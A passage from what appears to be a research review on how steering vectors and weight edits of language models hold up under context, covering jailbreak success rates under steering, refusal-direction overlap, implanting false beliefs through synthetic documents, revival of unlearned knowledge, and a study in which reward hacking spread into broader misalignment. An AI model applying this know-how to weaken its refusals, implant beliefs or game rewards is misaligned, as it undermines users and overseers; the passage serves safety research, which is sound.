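| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
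| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Li and colleagues describe this as attacks amplifying the effect of steering. That is true of most of the models in percentage points, which matters to anyone counting harmful answers. But harmful answers are rare without a jailbreak, so a floor effect could produce the same pattern even if steering and the jailbreak were additive in log-odds.

To explain why the effect of steering differed between traits, Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each trait's vector and a direction that controls refusal. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the five larger models, this similarity correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the effect of steering on the success of attacks that used one of the templates. Vectors that pointed partly away from refusal made attacks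 more successful. In Qwen2.5 32B, a cosine similarity 0.1 lower went with an attack success rate about 19 percentage points higher per unit of steering strength. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

Removing the overlap from the vectors reduced their average effect on attack success by only 15–25% in the five larger models, though it should have made them harmless if the overlap caused the whole effect. Li and colleagues give two possible reasons. The first is that refusal may involve further directions that the vectors still affect, which would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that several directions can control refusal. The second is that later layers may recreate the part that was removed. Vectors that overlap with the refusal direction may also share some other feature that causes most of the harm, in which case the overlap would predict the effect well without causing much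 of it.

Vectors that make attacks less successful also have side effects. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed partly towards refusal. It made jailbreaks less successful, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. The self-awareness vector reduced refusals of harmless requests. A drop in successful attacks is therefore not enough to show that a steering vector improves safety, because a model that refused every request would also show that drop.

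Vectors added for apparently harmless purposes can also weaken a model's defences. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered models to comply with ordinary requests or write in JSON, a standard data format. One automated jailbreak method succeeded 20% of the time without steering, 34% with the compliance vector and 26% with the JSON vector. A developer who adds a vector only to fix the output format therefore needs to repeat the model's safety tests, including jailbreak tests, with the vector on.

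## Edited facts when other text comes first

The effect of a weight edit, like that of a steering vector, can depend on the rest of the prompt. If a developer edits a model to change Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, the model should complete "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon", even if the user has just been talking about iPhones.

### How MEMIT stores a new fact

Most experiments on this question include MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), a successor to ROME that can change thousands of facts at once. Both are *locate-then-edit* methods, which identify the layers where a model recalls facts and then rewrite weights there. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes the steps.

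An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the activation at a token into a vector k, the *key*. The second, W, turns the key into a vector v, the *value*, which the MLP adds to the residual stream:

W k = v

At the last token of a subject's name ("Cook"), the key mostly identifies the subject, and the value carries facts about it, such as the employer. Attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. MEMIT changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

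To find the key, MEMIT runs the model on the prompt several times, each time with a different short opening in front, and averages the keys at the subject's last token. It then uses gradient descent to find a change to the residual stream at that token that makes the new answer likely. A penalty discourages changing what the model predicts after a neutral prompt such as "Tim Cook is a". MEMIT divides the change among several layers, so that each layer has a vector r to add to its old value.

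The last step is a least-squares problem. MEMIT looks for a weight change Δ that gives the edited keys their new values while leaving the values of other keys, sampled from ordinary text, as they were. The solution is

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the edited facts, the columns of R are the changes r, and C summarises the keys from ordinary text.

With a single edited fact, the formula shows what happens at some other key k′:

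Δk′ = [kᵀ (C + k kᵀ)⁻¹ k′] r

The part in brackets is a single number, so editing one fact works like adding a fixed steering vector r at a strength that depends on how well the current key matches the stored one. The strength is close to 1 when the subject appears as it did during editing, and should be close to 0 at most other tokens. With thousands of edited facts, a key can partly match several stored keys, which adds a mixture of their vectors.

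### How earlier text interferes

The key at "Cook" depends on all the text before it, so a new opening changes the match. Park and colleagues measured how far the key moved in Llama 3 8B when they changed either the opening or the subject in 1,000 sets of sentences. Their figures add up to an average squared distance of 3.2 for a new opening and 22.6 for a new subject. The opening had about a seventh of the effect, so an edit should usually still work after a short, unrelated opening.

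Earlier text can also compete with the edit, because attention can carry other information to the end of the prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied edited models that returned to the old answer when the prompt began with text about it. This prefix was a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it, or a question such as whether Joe Biden is the US president. They copied activations from a run with the prefix into a run without it, one position and layer at a time. Copying early-layer activations at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely. Copying late-layer activations at the end of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

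Some attention heads in the late layers promoted the old answer. When Xie and colleagues switched these heads off in Llama 3 8B after MEMIT edits, the old answer's probability fell from 57% to 37%, but the new answer's rose only from 16% to 18%, so the heads are only part of the cause. They may have been copying the old answer from the prefix instead of recalling it from training, since the prefixes were about that answer and usually named it.

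These experiments explain how edits fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Xie and colleagues built their test set from facts on which edited models had already reverted, so their reversion rates, over 70% for some methods, do not apply to edited facts in general.

### One sentence before the question

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* introduced CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) to measure how often edits fail. It covers 21,782 facts. For each fact, the researchers looked up entities that the database Wikidata links to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. They preferred rare words because these are more specific to one fact. Another model then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each chosen word, to place before the edited statement. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan from a basketball player to a soccer player, a sentence related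 to the old answer mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation. Other sentences name the subject, the old answer or the new answer directly.

The researchers made 1,000 edits with MEMIT in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and let the model write up to 50 tokens. An edit succeeded only if the text contained the new answer and never mentioned the old one. The last two columns here are calculated from the published rates:

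| Sentence before the statement | Unedited model | After MEMIT | Effect of edit in points | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 89.6 | 6.6 |
| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 85.3 | 6.3 |
| Word related to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 81.3 | 6.2 |
| Word related to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 71.8 | 5.7 |
| Names the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 46.0 | 5.4 |
| Word related to the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% | 75.0 | 3.9 |
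| Names the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 53.5 | 3.1 |

A sentence naming the old answer cuts the edited model's success rate almost in half, to 46.4%. The sentence also makes the new answer rarer in the unedited model, so some of this drop would occur even if the sentence and the edit did not interact. If their effects were additive in log-odds, the edited model would have succeeded 75% of the time. The observed rate is much lower, so by this measure the sentence weakens the edit (the interaction contrast is −1.3). Even with the sentence present, the edit multiplies the odds of success by about 200.

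The success rate is highest when the sentence names the new answer, but the edit adds the least in log-odds in that case. With that sentence, the unedited model already passes the test 40% of the time, presumably by repeating the answer from the prompt.

### How much of the fall comes from the success rule

Some replies that count as failures are reasonable. In one example, an edit changed Guillaume Durand's office from bishop to pope. The edited model wrote that he was pope but then described the pope as the bishop of Rome, which counted as a failure because it mentioned the old answer. Another edited model wrote that people in Colombia understand English, then added that the official language is Spanish. Such mentions are more likely when an earlier sentence names the old answer, because the subject has already come up.

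A second test in the same paper helps estimate the size of this effect. After a word related to the old answer, MEMIT's success was 86.5% with a 10-token window and 72.7% with a 50-token window. A reply that passes at 10 tokens can fail at 50 only if it mentions the old answer in between. If both tests used the same edited model, at least 14% of the replies gave the new answer first and mentioned the old one later, which is about half of all the failures at 50 tokens. The paper gives no 10-token figure for sentences that name the old answer, where the rule probably matters most.

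Park and colleagues also ran CHED on Llama 3 8B, where MEMIT's success rate barely fell, from 76.2% with no preceding sentence to 73.6% after one that mentioned the old answer. Under their main scoring rule, an edit succeeds if each token of the new answer is the model's top choice, regardless of what follows. If they used that rule here too, it could explain most of the difference between the earlier experiment's 44-point drop and this drop of less than 3 points. They also edited five layers in ten batches of 100 facts, whereas the earlier experiment edited one layer, which may be why their success rate was lower even without a preceding sentence.

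A lenient rule can also mislead. Many papers count an edit as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* tested MEND, an older editing method, under both rules with no sentence before the prompt. MEND succeeded 51.5% of the time under the lenient rule, about the same as a coin toss, and 1.8% under the strict one.

The strict rule suits a developer who wants the model to stop mentioning an outdated fact, but it exaggerates the damage for someone asking whether the edit still determines the answer. Reporting the first answer separately from later mentions of the outdated fact would serve both.

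### Text from the user

In the main CHED test, the sentence and the edited statement form one piece of plain text. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* also tried putting the sentence in a user message and having the model continue the statement in its reply. As controls, the researchers replaced the related word with a random one, or the whole sentence with a random sentence. These are the success rates for MEMIT with the 10-token window and sentences about the old answer:

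| Text in front | Plain text | User message |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a related word | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| Sentence with a random word | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Random sentence | 92.4% | 87.4% |

Moving the sentence into a user message lowered the score by 3 to 5 points in the controls and by almost 13 points when the sentence contained a related word. The chat format alone therefore explains only part of the drop. In plain text, the related word lowered the score hardly more than a random one, but in a user message it lowered the score by a further 11 points.

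The researchers suspect that chat training makes models pay more attention to what users write. Consistent with this, the related word received the most attention of any word in the sentence in 59% of cases in plain text and 70% in a user message. But this comparison did not involve changing the attention, so it does not show that attention causes the failures.

The effect of the related word looks smaller when measured by the average probability of the new answer. In plain text, this probability was 71% with a related word and 70% with a random one, and in a user message it was 64% and 67%. The related word may therefore work mainly by making the old answer more likely, which can change the model's top choice even when the new answer loses little probability.

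### Training the edit on distracting sentences

MEMIT already uses several openings when it computes keys and values, but they are generic text starting with words such as "The" or "Because". *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* proposes a variant, CoRE (Context Robust Editing), which uses 15 sentences built around the subject, the old answer and the new answer. While CoRE searches for the new value, it also penalises differences between the activations that these sentences produce:

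penalty = λ/(L·D) × Σ over layers Σ over pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations after two different sentences, L is the number of layers, D is the length of each activation vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, MEMIT edits made the activations differ more between contexts than they had before editing.

In Llama 3 8B, the two changes had these effects under the strict 50-token rule:

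| Text in front | MEMIT | Varied sentences only | Full CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| Word related to the old answer | 72.7% | 80.1% | 83.1% |
| Names the old answer | 46.4% | 49.8% | 55.4% |

CoRE gains little without a preceding sentence, so most of its benefit is resistance to context. The related words, on which it gains 10 points, are also a fair test of generalisation, because CoRE's own sentences use the answers and not the related words. When the preceding sentence names the old answer, CoRE still fails almost half the time under this rule. In Mistral 7B, it raised the success rate for such sentences from 50.5% to 63.0%. In the older GPT-J, it also improved on MEMIT, but the PMET method did about as well.

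EMMET, another relative of MEMIT, resisted context better than CoRE in Llama 3 8B, succeeding 78.0% of the time when the sentence named the old answer. But its average score on five tests of general ability was 7.4, compared with 49.9 for the unedited model and 47.6 for CoRE. It also changed facts that should have stayed the same. On questions about other subjects with the same old answer, such as another Apple employee, the EMMET-edited model was right 14.7% of the time, down from 48.1% before editing. A model that gave the new answer for nearly every subject would appear very resistant to context.

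The damage does not seem inherent in the method. In GPT-J, EMMET again had the highest success rates after most kinds of preceding sentence, and its scores on two general tests were only slightly below those of the unedited model. Claims that an edit resists context therefore need ability tests on the same model.

Even those tests can miss side effects. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports that many edits in a row can change how much a model relies on outside documents, even for unedited facts.

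### Longer prefixes

The CHED sentences are short, so they don't show how well an edit works late in a long conversation. In *EAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) edited 200 facts, then varied the length of the preceding text from 0 to 200 tokens. They counted an edit as successful if the model's top prediction was the new answer, so a later mention of the old answer did not count against it.

With MEMIT in Llama 2 7B, success fell from 98.5% with no preceding text to about 84% after only 5 tokens, 77% after 50 and 67% after 200. The first 5 tokens lowered success nearly as much as the next 195. In DeepSeek 7B, success fell from 99.5% to 82% after 200 tokens. Qwen2.5 7B was much more stable, losing only about 4 points between 5 and 200 tokens. Preceding text can weaken an edit even under a rule that ignores later mentions, but how much depends heavily on the model.

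Dai and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between edits. If two facts have similar keys but need very different changes, the least-squares solution is a compromise between them. A prefix that shifts the keys can make this worse. In Llama 2, edits to the ten facts with the least conflict succeeded 90% of the time after a 50-token prefix, compared with 45% for the ten with the most. Their method, EAMET, makes the required changes similar where the keys are similar. It lost at most 7 points with prefixes of up to 200 tokens.

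Text placed before a question can make an edit less likely to succeed even when it is unrelated to the edited fact. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that adding a task instruction before the question lowered success for every editing method it tested. A developer whose product always includes a system prompt should therefore test edits with that prompt in place.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well edited facts persist after thousands of tokens of other text. The closest is *DocMEdit* (2025), which had models rewrite whole documents to reflect new facts. Almost all methods failed on documents well beyond a length of 512 (presumably tokens). But rewriting a long document is hard even for a model that knows the new fact, so these failures may have little to do with the edit.

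Length alone may do limited harm to an edit, because a weight edit acts again each time the subject comes up, whereas a steering vector added at one early token is diluted as the text grows. If the question names the subject, the edited layers supply the new answer close to where the model has to produce it. But a long conversation can contain more mentions of the old answer. An experiment could separate the effect of length from the effect of these mentions by comparing neutral text with text about the old answer at the same lengths, up to tens of thousands of tokens.

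### Facts that need their original context

Edits can also fail when text that was present during editing is missing later. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, studied edits made by training a model to predict a passage word by word, which doesn't require breaking the passage into subject, relation and object. They edited Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with three common fine-tuning methods, then asked the models about individual facts from each passage.

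The models recalled facts from the beginning of a passage much better than later ones, with a score for word overlap with the correct answer falling by as much as 56% between early and late facts. When Zhou and colleagues put the original preceding text back in front of the question, the probability of the correct answer recovered almost completely, which suggests that the late facts were not simply missing from the model. They made sure that this text did not contain the answer, so the model could not have copied it. The text might still have narrowed down the possible answers, and giving it to an unedited model would show by how much.

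They explain this *context reliance* with a simplified transformer trained for one step on one example. Attention mixes a relevant token, such as the subject, with an incidental one from earlier in the passage, and training ties the new answer to the mixture. Suppose the mixture is 20% relevant token and 80% incidental token, and treat the two as perpendicular vectors of length one. Training raises the new answer's score in proportion to the match between the mixture seen in training and the one seen later:

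| Tokens present in the question | Boost to the new answer | Support for the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Relevant token only | 0.2 | 1 |

The old answer depends on the relevant token alone, so its support grows when that token gets all the attention. The model gives the new answer when the original context is present but reverts to the old one without it. The edit and its context therefore interact positively, whereas in the CHED tests, a sentence about the old answer made the edit less effective. In both cases, the model's activations when it answers differ from those during editing.

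Two simple remedies did not work. Splitting the passage into single sentences helped slightly with late facts but harmed early ones, perhaps because it was no longer clear whom words such as "he" referred to. Training on several paraphrases of the passage lowered scores at every position.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose COIN (Context-Independent editing), which trains the model to make the same prediction from the last few tokens as from the whole preceding text. For each token t, it adds the penalty

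KL( P(next token | all tokens up to t) ‖ P(next token | last k tokens up to t) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. A second penalty limits changes to how the edited layer responds to ordinary text.

In the main comparison, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the word-overlap score by 41.8% from the first fact to those after the sixth, while with COIN the score fell by 22.9%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fixed window causes much of the remaining decline, because some facts need more than the last k tokens to make sense. For example, a sentence that begins with "he" is clear only if the window reaches back to the person's name.

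## Edited facts when the context argues against them

Users may tell an edited model that its new answer is wrong, or insist on the old one. Tests of edited facts usually consist of short, direct questions, so *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) introduced prompts that imitate such disputes. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of edit using two of these prompts, one that casts doubt on the new answer and one that suggests the old answer is correct.

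The table shows how often a model gave the new answer after each of four kinds of edit. ROME rewrites weights. Activation addition adds the difference between the activations for two prompts. The third edit changes only the prompt, by placing "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. SAKE (Steering Activations for Knowledge Editing) is the researchers' own method. The challenges cover 150 facts, and the results without a challenge come from a separate test on 2,000 facts.

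| Model | Edit | No challenge | Doubt about the new answer | Old answer asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | >99% | 33% | 14% |
| | Activation addition | 85% | 82% | 81% |
| | Prompt only | – | 4% | 3% |
| | SAKE | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | >99% | 1% | 23% |
| | Activation addition | 90% | 83% | 98% |
| | Prompt only | – | 0% | 4% |
| | SAKE | 98% | 92% | 99% |

ROME edits worked almost every time when the prompt didn't challenge them, but usually failed when it did. In Llama 2, expressing doubt made the edits fail more often than asserting the old answer did, which seems the opposite of what one would expect. The doubting prompt is repetitive and models often repeat it, so in many of these failures the model may not have returned to the old answer.

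SAKE acts at the last token of the prompt, after the final layer. To build an edit, Scialanga and colleagues collected activations for about 100 paraphrases of the statement. They then collected activations for the same paraphrases with an instruction that made the unedited model give the new answer. A linear map moves the first set onto the second:

m(h) = μₜ + A(h − μₛ)

Here μₛ and μₜ are the average activations for the old and new answers, and the matrix A makes the spread of the two sets match as well.

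No layers follow the edit, so none can restore the old answer. But a challenge that shifts the activation h by δ still shifts the mapped activation by Aδ, and a large enough shift could bring the old answer back. The edit also applies only to prompts within a set distance of the paraphrases, so a long argument might move the prompt out of range.

A method that resists challenges may still generalise poorly. Activation addition withstood both prompts well but produced the new answer for only 30–34% of paraphrased questions.

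### Why an edit in the prompt is the easiest to argue away

Editing a fact in the prompt doesn't change the weights, which still hold the old answer. The words "Imagine that" may also lead the model to treat the new fact as pretend and abandon it when the user objects.

A challenge can also cancel an edit made by a statement in the prompt, by leading the model to disregard that statement. It cannot cancel a weight edit this way, because a weight edit is not a statement in the context. Suppose the log-odds of the new answer are −6 in the unedited model (0.2%), and that a weight edit and a statement in the prompt each raise them to 3 (95%). A challenge that merely subtracted 5 would lower both to −2 (12%). If it also led the model to disregard the statement, the log-odds for the prompt edit would return to −6.

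### Implanted beliefs under challenge

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested stronger prompts. For each false fact, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. They compared prompting with AlphaEdit, a newer method related to MEMIT, and with *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), which trains a model on generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true. They used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

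They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They then challenged the model in three ways:

- A system prompt said that the model had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles.
- The model had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact.
- A second model argued against the fact for four turns.

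Models given the false facts in a prompt used them in ordinary tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on the facts through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) mostly kept them, except for some of the most implausible. For example, the model trained on an altered law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

AlphaEdit did poorly even when the edited facts went unchallenged, so we can learn little from its results about how well edited facts resist argument. The method links one subject to one object, but these facts were stories several sentences long, so Slocum and colleagues had to break them into separate claims.

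Longer reasoning did not help SDF models recognize that implanted facts were false. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and varied the amount of reasoning in four ways, including asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps. Up to about 1,200 tokens, the amount of reasoning had almost no relationship with belief in the facts. Beyond that, the model only repeated itself. It changed its position on a fact during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Current models may not have learned to use extra reasoning to question what they believe.

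Evidence reduced belief in the implanted facts more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search that returned the false account shifted the unedited model's answers about as much for most kinds of fact. Both models were responding to an authoritative document, whether or not it was true. The same kind of material had less effect when it came from a user, and the least effect in a system prompt.

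Slocum and colleagues also combined SDF with a system prompt that asserted the same false fact. The prompt slightly strengthened belief in two categories of fact but significantly weakened belief in the most implausible facts. Since prompting alone could make a model use many of the facts, the effects of the two methods are not simply additive. The prompt may have weakened belief by drawing attention to how absurd the claims were, but the experiment did not test this.

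### Teaching a model to trust its prompt

Training can change how a model treats facts in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then tested the model by putting new false facts in the tag. The model passed if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source.

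On simple questions, the original model passed 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model scored low partly because answers that cited the prompt counted as failures. In a smaller test, it acted on the fact in 30% of answers, but only 8% of answers did so without citing the prompt. Counting citations as failures suits researchers who want to implant a belief, but most users would prefer an answer that cites its source.

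When a user twice said that the prompted fact was wrong, the trained model held to it more often than the original model did, but less often than a model that had that one fact trained into its weights with SDF. After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the facts, but at most 20% of the time it did so without citing the prompt.

Measurements inside the models give mixed evidence about whether prompted facts count as beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates middle-layer activations into the words they are likely to lead to. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact. This signal almost disappeared after training. Slocum and colleagues used a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. It classified most prompted false facts as true, even in a model without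 special training. They used a larger model and chose especially persuasive prompts for it, which may explain the difference.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a LessWrong post, argues that existing tests cannot distinguish believing a claim from role-playing the belief. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, which a model may refuse to role-play. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test, using situations in which a wrong answer would cause harm. For two categories of fact, a model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than an SDF model did. This makes pure role-play a less likely explanation for SDF's effect, at least for those facts.

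A model can also keep a belief when argued with, without that belief guiding what it learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task instead of solving it. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave more widely, but a prompt that presents the hacking as acceptable during training can prevent the spread. They put this message into about 56,000 synthetic documents instead. A model trained on these documents defended the idea in debates and under adversarial prompts.

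The researchers then trained the SDF model on coding problems whose tests it could cheat. It became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents, scoring 0.37–0.55 across runs compared with 0.25–0.36. Putting the message in the training prompt prevented the wider misbehaviour, but one such prompt worked unreliably on the SDF model, even though it agreed with the documents. Here again, an edit and a prompt with the same message did not reinforce each other.

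### When removed knowledge comes back

Some edits are meant to remove knowledge, such as private data or dangerous technical information, instead of replacing it. This is called *unlearning*. If the model gives the information again after someone adds text to the prompt, either the text revived knowledge that training had only suppressed, or the model got the information from the text itself.

The difference matters for safety because a model that recalls a revived memory gives users information they did not have, whereas one that only reads the text repeats what the user supplied. It may still help the user by explaining that text or combining it with other knowledge.

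An experimenter can test for a revived memory with prompts that hint at the information without containing it. The experimenter should also give these prompts to a model that never learned the information, in case the hints are enough to guess the answer. To test whether a model is just reading the answer from the prompt, the experimenter can replace the true answer there with an invented one. If the model repeats the invented answer just as readily, its success with the true one is not evidence of memory.

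The experiments by Slocum and colleagues resemble this design, although SDF replaces a fact instead of deleting it. Their instruction to answer from first principles did not contain the old answer, so models could return to it only from memory. SDF models mostly kept the new answer. The search result did contain the old answer, and the comparison with the unedited model works like the test with an invented answer. There was little sign that a surviving memory made the truth easier to accept, because the false account was about as persuasive as the true one.

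Locate-then-edit methods may leave more of the original knowledge in the model. Xie and colleagues decomposed the late attention heads that bring back old answers and found directions that encode the original knowledge, which suggests that some of it survived the edit. But these heads may only be copying the old answer from the prompt, and copying would also require a direction that represents the answer. A return to the old answer is better evidence of surviving memory when the CHED sentences in the prompt hint at that answer without containing it.

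### Many edits and the judgement of evidence

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested how it judged documents about 174 other facts, which the unedited model knew well. For a question q and a document c, Anand measured

M(q, c) = log P(alternative answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

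A positive M means the model prefers the alternative answer. The documents either matched the model's memory, reported a real change, made a plain false claim, or made that false claim with unsupported authority.

On plain false claims, editing shrank the spread of M by more than a third, so the edited model distinguished less between cases. The effect of the edits on this log-odds scale depended on the fact, because adding the same amount to M for every fact would have moved the average but left the spread unchanged.

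To see whether this did any harm, Anand ranked each model's decisions by confidence, measured by the absolute value of M. A system that answers only when it is confident should make fewer errors. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) averages the error rate over every confidence cutoff, so a higher AURC is worse.

| Change to the model | MMLU score | Perplexity | Spread relative to the unedited model | Rise in AURC |
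|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Cautious fine-tuning | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Most severe random noise | 37.25% | 26.0 | – | 0.088 |

(MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.)

The error rate on the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident rose from 21.7% to 34.2% after editing. Fine-tuning made the model rely more on its memory (the median shift in log-odds towards the document's answer was −8.5), while MEMIT made it rely slightly more on documents (+1.7).

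General damage may explain much of the fine-tuned model's result. Its perplexity tripled, and random noise that caused similar perplexity produced most of the same rise in AURC. Anand emphasises this model because its MMLU score did not change, but MEMIT is stronger evidence that editing itself causes the problem, since it did more harm than the most severe noise while raising perplexity only slightly.

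Another control trained each edit towards the answer to a different fact. After 100 edits, this control produced the full loss of spread seen with a more aggressive kind of fine-tuning. Anand therefore treated the loss as a side effect of fine-tuning and left it out of the main findings.

MEMIT's changes to five layers reduced spread by 38% when applied together, but the losses from applying each change separately added up to only 3%. Testing one layer at a time would have missed this damage.

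Anand also gave the models search results that always included a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% with MEMIT and 47.1% with fine-tuning. Ordinary searches rarely return such a mixture, so the loss in normal use may be smaller. In Mistral 7B, AURC rose by 0.047 to 0.149 after cautious fine-tuning, depending only on the order of the edits.

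Standard editing tests would not have revealed these changes, and they did not reveal worse ones. After 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and editing method fell to about chance on MMLU, even though every edit still succeeded.

### When an edit should yield

A model is sometimes right to yield to context. Scialanga and colleagues tested edits that inserted false facts, so a model that returned to its old answer gave the true one. Du, Kümpel and colleagues, in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, start from the idea that a model should sometimes accept what users believe and sometimes keep to its own knowledge. They distinguish 17 ways to express a belief, which differ in form, evidence, certainty and tone, so that researchers can measure whether wording alone changes a model's answer.

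How far a model should yield to text that contradicts it depends on how much more likely that text would be if the model were wrong than if it were right. Suppose users object to 40% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. An objection halves the odds that the answer is right, so a model that gave its answer a probability of 95% should lower it to about 90%. But suppose a reliable, dated document would report a change of president 90% of the time if it had happened and 1% of the time if it had not. A model that gave the change a probability of 5% should raise it to about 83%.

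Whether an edit should override the context also depends on the edit's purpose. If an edit updates an outdated fact, the model should still accept a newer change reported in a reliable document. If an edit removes dangerous knowledge, a user's claim to be authorised should not undo it. Researchers who implant a false belief to test a model's behaviour need the belief to last at least until the test is over.

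A developer who wants a model to weigh evidence has to measure both how often it accepts unsupported claims and how often it accepts good corrections. The SAKE tests cover only the first, and a model that ignored its context entirely could get a perfect score on them. Search results are especially difficult because Slocum and colleagues found they were the most persuasive kind of context, and anyone can publish a web page.

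## How to design an experiment that detects interactions

A two-by-two experiment can show whether one steering strength interacts with one prompt. To find out whether steering keeps its effect as examples accumulate, instructions change and the context grows, an experimenter needs more factors and more levels of each. Here is one possible design:

| Factor | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
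| Steering strength | −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| In-context examples | 0, 4, 16, 64, 128 | 5 |
| System prompt | None, calling for the behaviour, opposing it | 3 |
| Context length | 8,000 or 32,000 tokens | 2 |

A *full factorial* design runs every combination of levels, which here gives 7 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 210 cells. With 200 questions per cell, this requires 42,000 runs. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, each run takes a single pass through the model, because the experimenter can read the probability of the answer directly.

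Adding examples normally lengthens the prompt, so the design has to vary the number of examples and the prompt length separately. If an example averages 50 tokens, 128 examples take up 6,400 tokens, which fit in the shorter context, and neutral text can fill the rest. This filler should go between the system prompt and the examples, so that the examples always come right before the question. The experimenter also has to steer the same token positions in every cell, since dilution depends on which positions are steered.

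Different comparisons between cells estimate different things:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Steering | The average effect of steering over all the prompts in the design |
| Steering × examples | How that effect changes as examples accumulate |
| Steering × system prompt | How it changes when an instruction calls for the behaviour or opposes it |
| Steering × length | How it changes when the context grows but the examples stay the same |
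| Steering × examples × system prompt | Whether an instruction changes the way examples strengthen or weaken steering |

The three-way interaction is the interaction contrast for steering and examples with the opposing system prompt, minus the same contrast with no system prompt. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which varied the format, persona and urgency of coding prompts, uses a looser definition. It subtracts only the three separate effects from the combined effect, so the remainder also includes the pairwise interactions. If each pair lowered the score by an extra 5 points and there was no three-way interaction, this measure would still be −15.

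### Effects on single questions

Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define main effects and interactions for each unit of an experiment, such as a patient or a school. Each unit has a *potential outcome* for every combination of treatments, which is the result it would have under that combination. Most experiments reveal only one potential outcome per unit, because a patient who has taken two drugs, for example, can't also have taken neither.

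This limit mostly doesn't apply to language models. An experimenter can ask the same model the same question in all 210 cells, starting each run with an empty context, and so measure the interaction for each question. An average interaction of zero might hide a mix of questions on which long prompts strengthen steering and questions on which they weaken it. Dasgupta and colleagues note that the median of the unit-level effects, or another quantile, can be more meaningful than the average.

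The framework assumes that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, and that no treatment has hidden versions. Runs that share a conversation or a leftover cache violate the first assumption. The second is harder to satisfy because "an opposing system prompt" could be any of thousands of sentences with different effects.

### Choosing a baseline

When a factor has more than two levels, the size of an interaction can depend on which level is the baseline. Suppose steering adds 1.0 to a behaviour's log-odds when there is no system prompt, 0.6 with a system prompt that calls for the behaviour and 0.2 with one that opposes it. The opposing prompt has the largest interaction (−0.8) if the baseline is no system prompt. If the opposing prompt is the baseline instead, its interaction is zero by definition, and the condition with no system prompt has the largest (+0.8).

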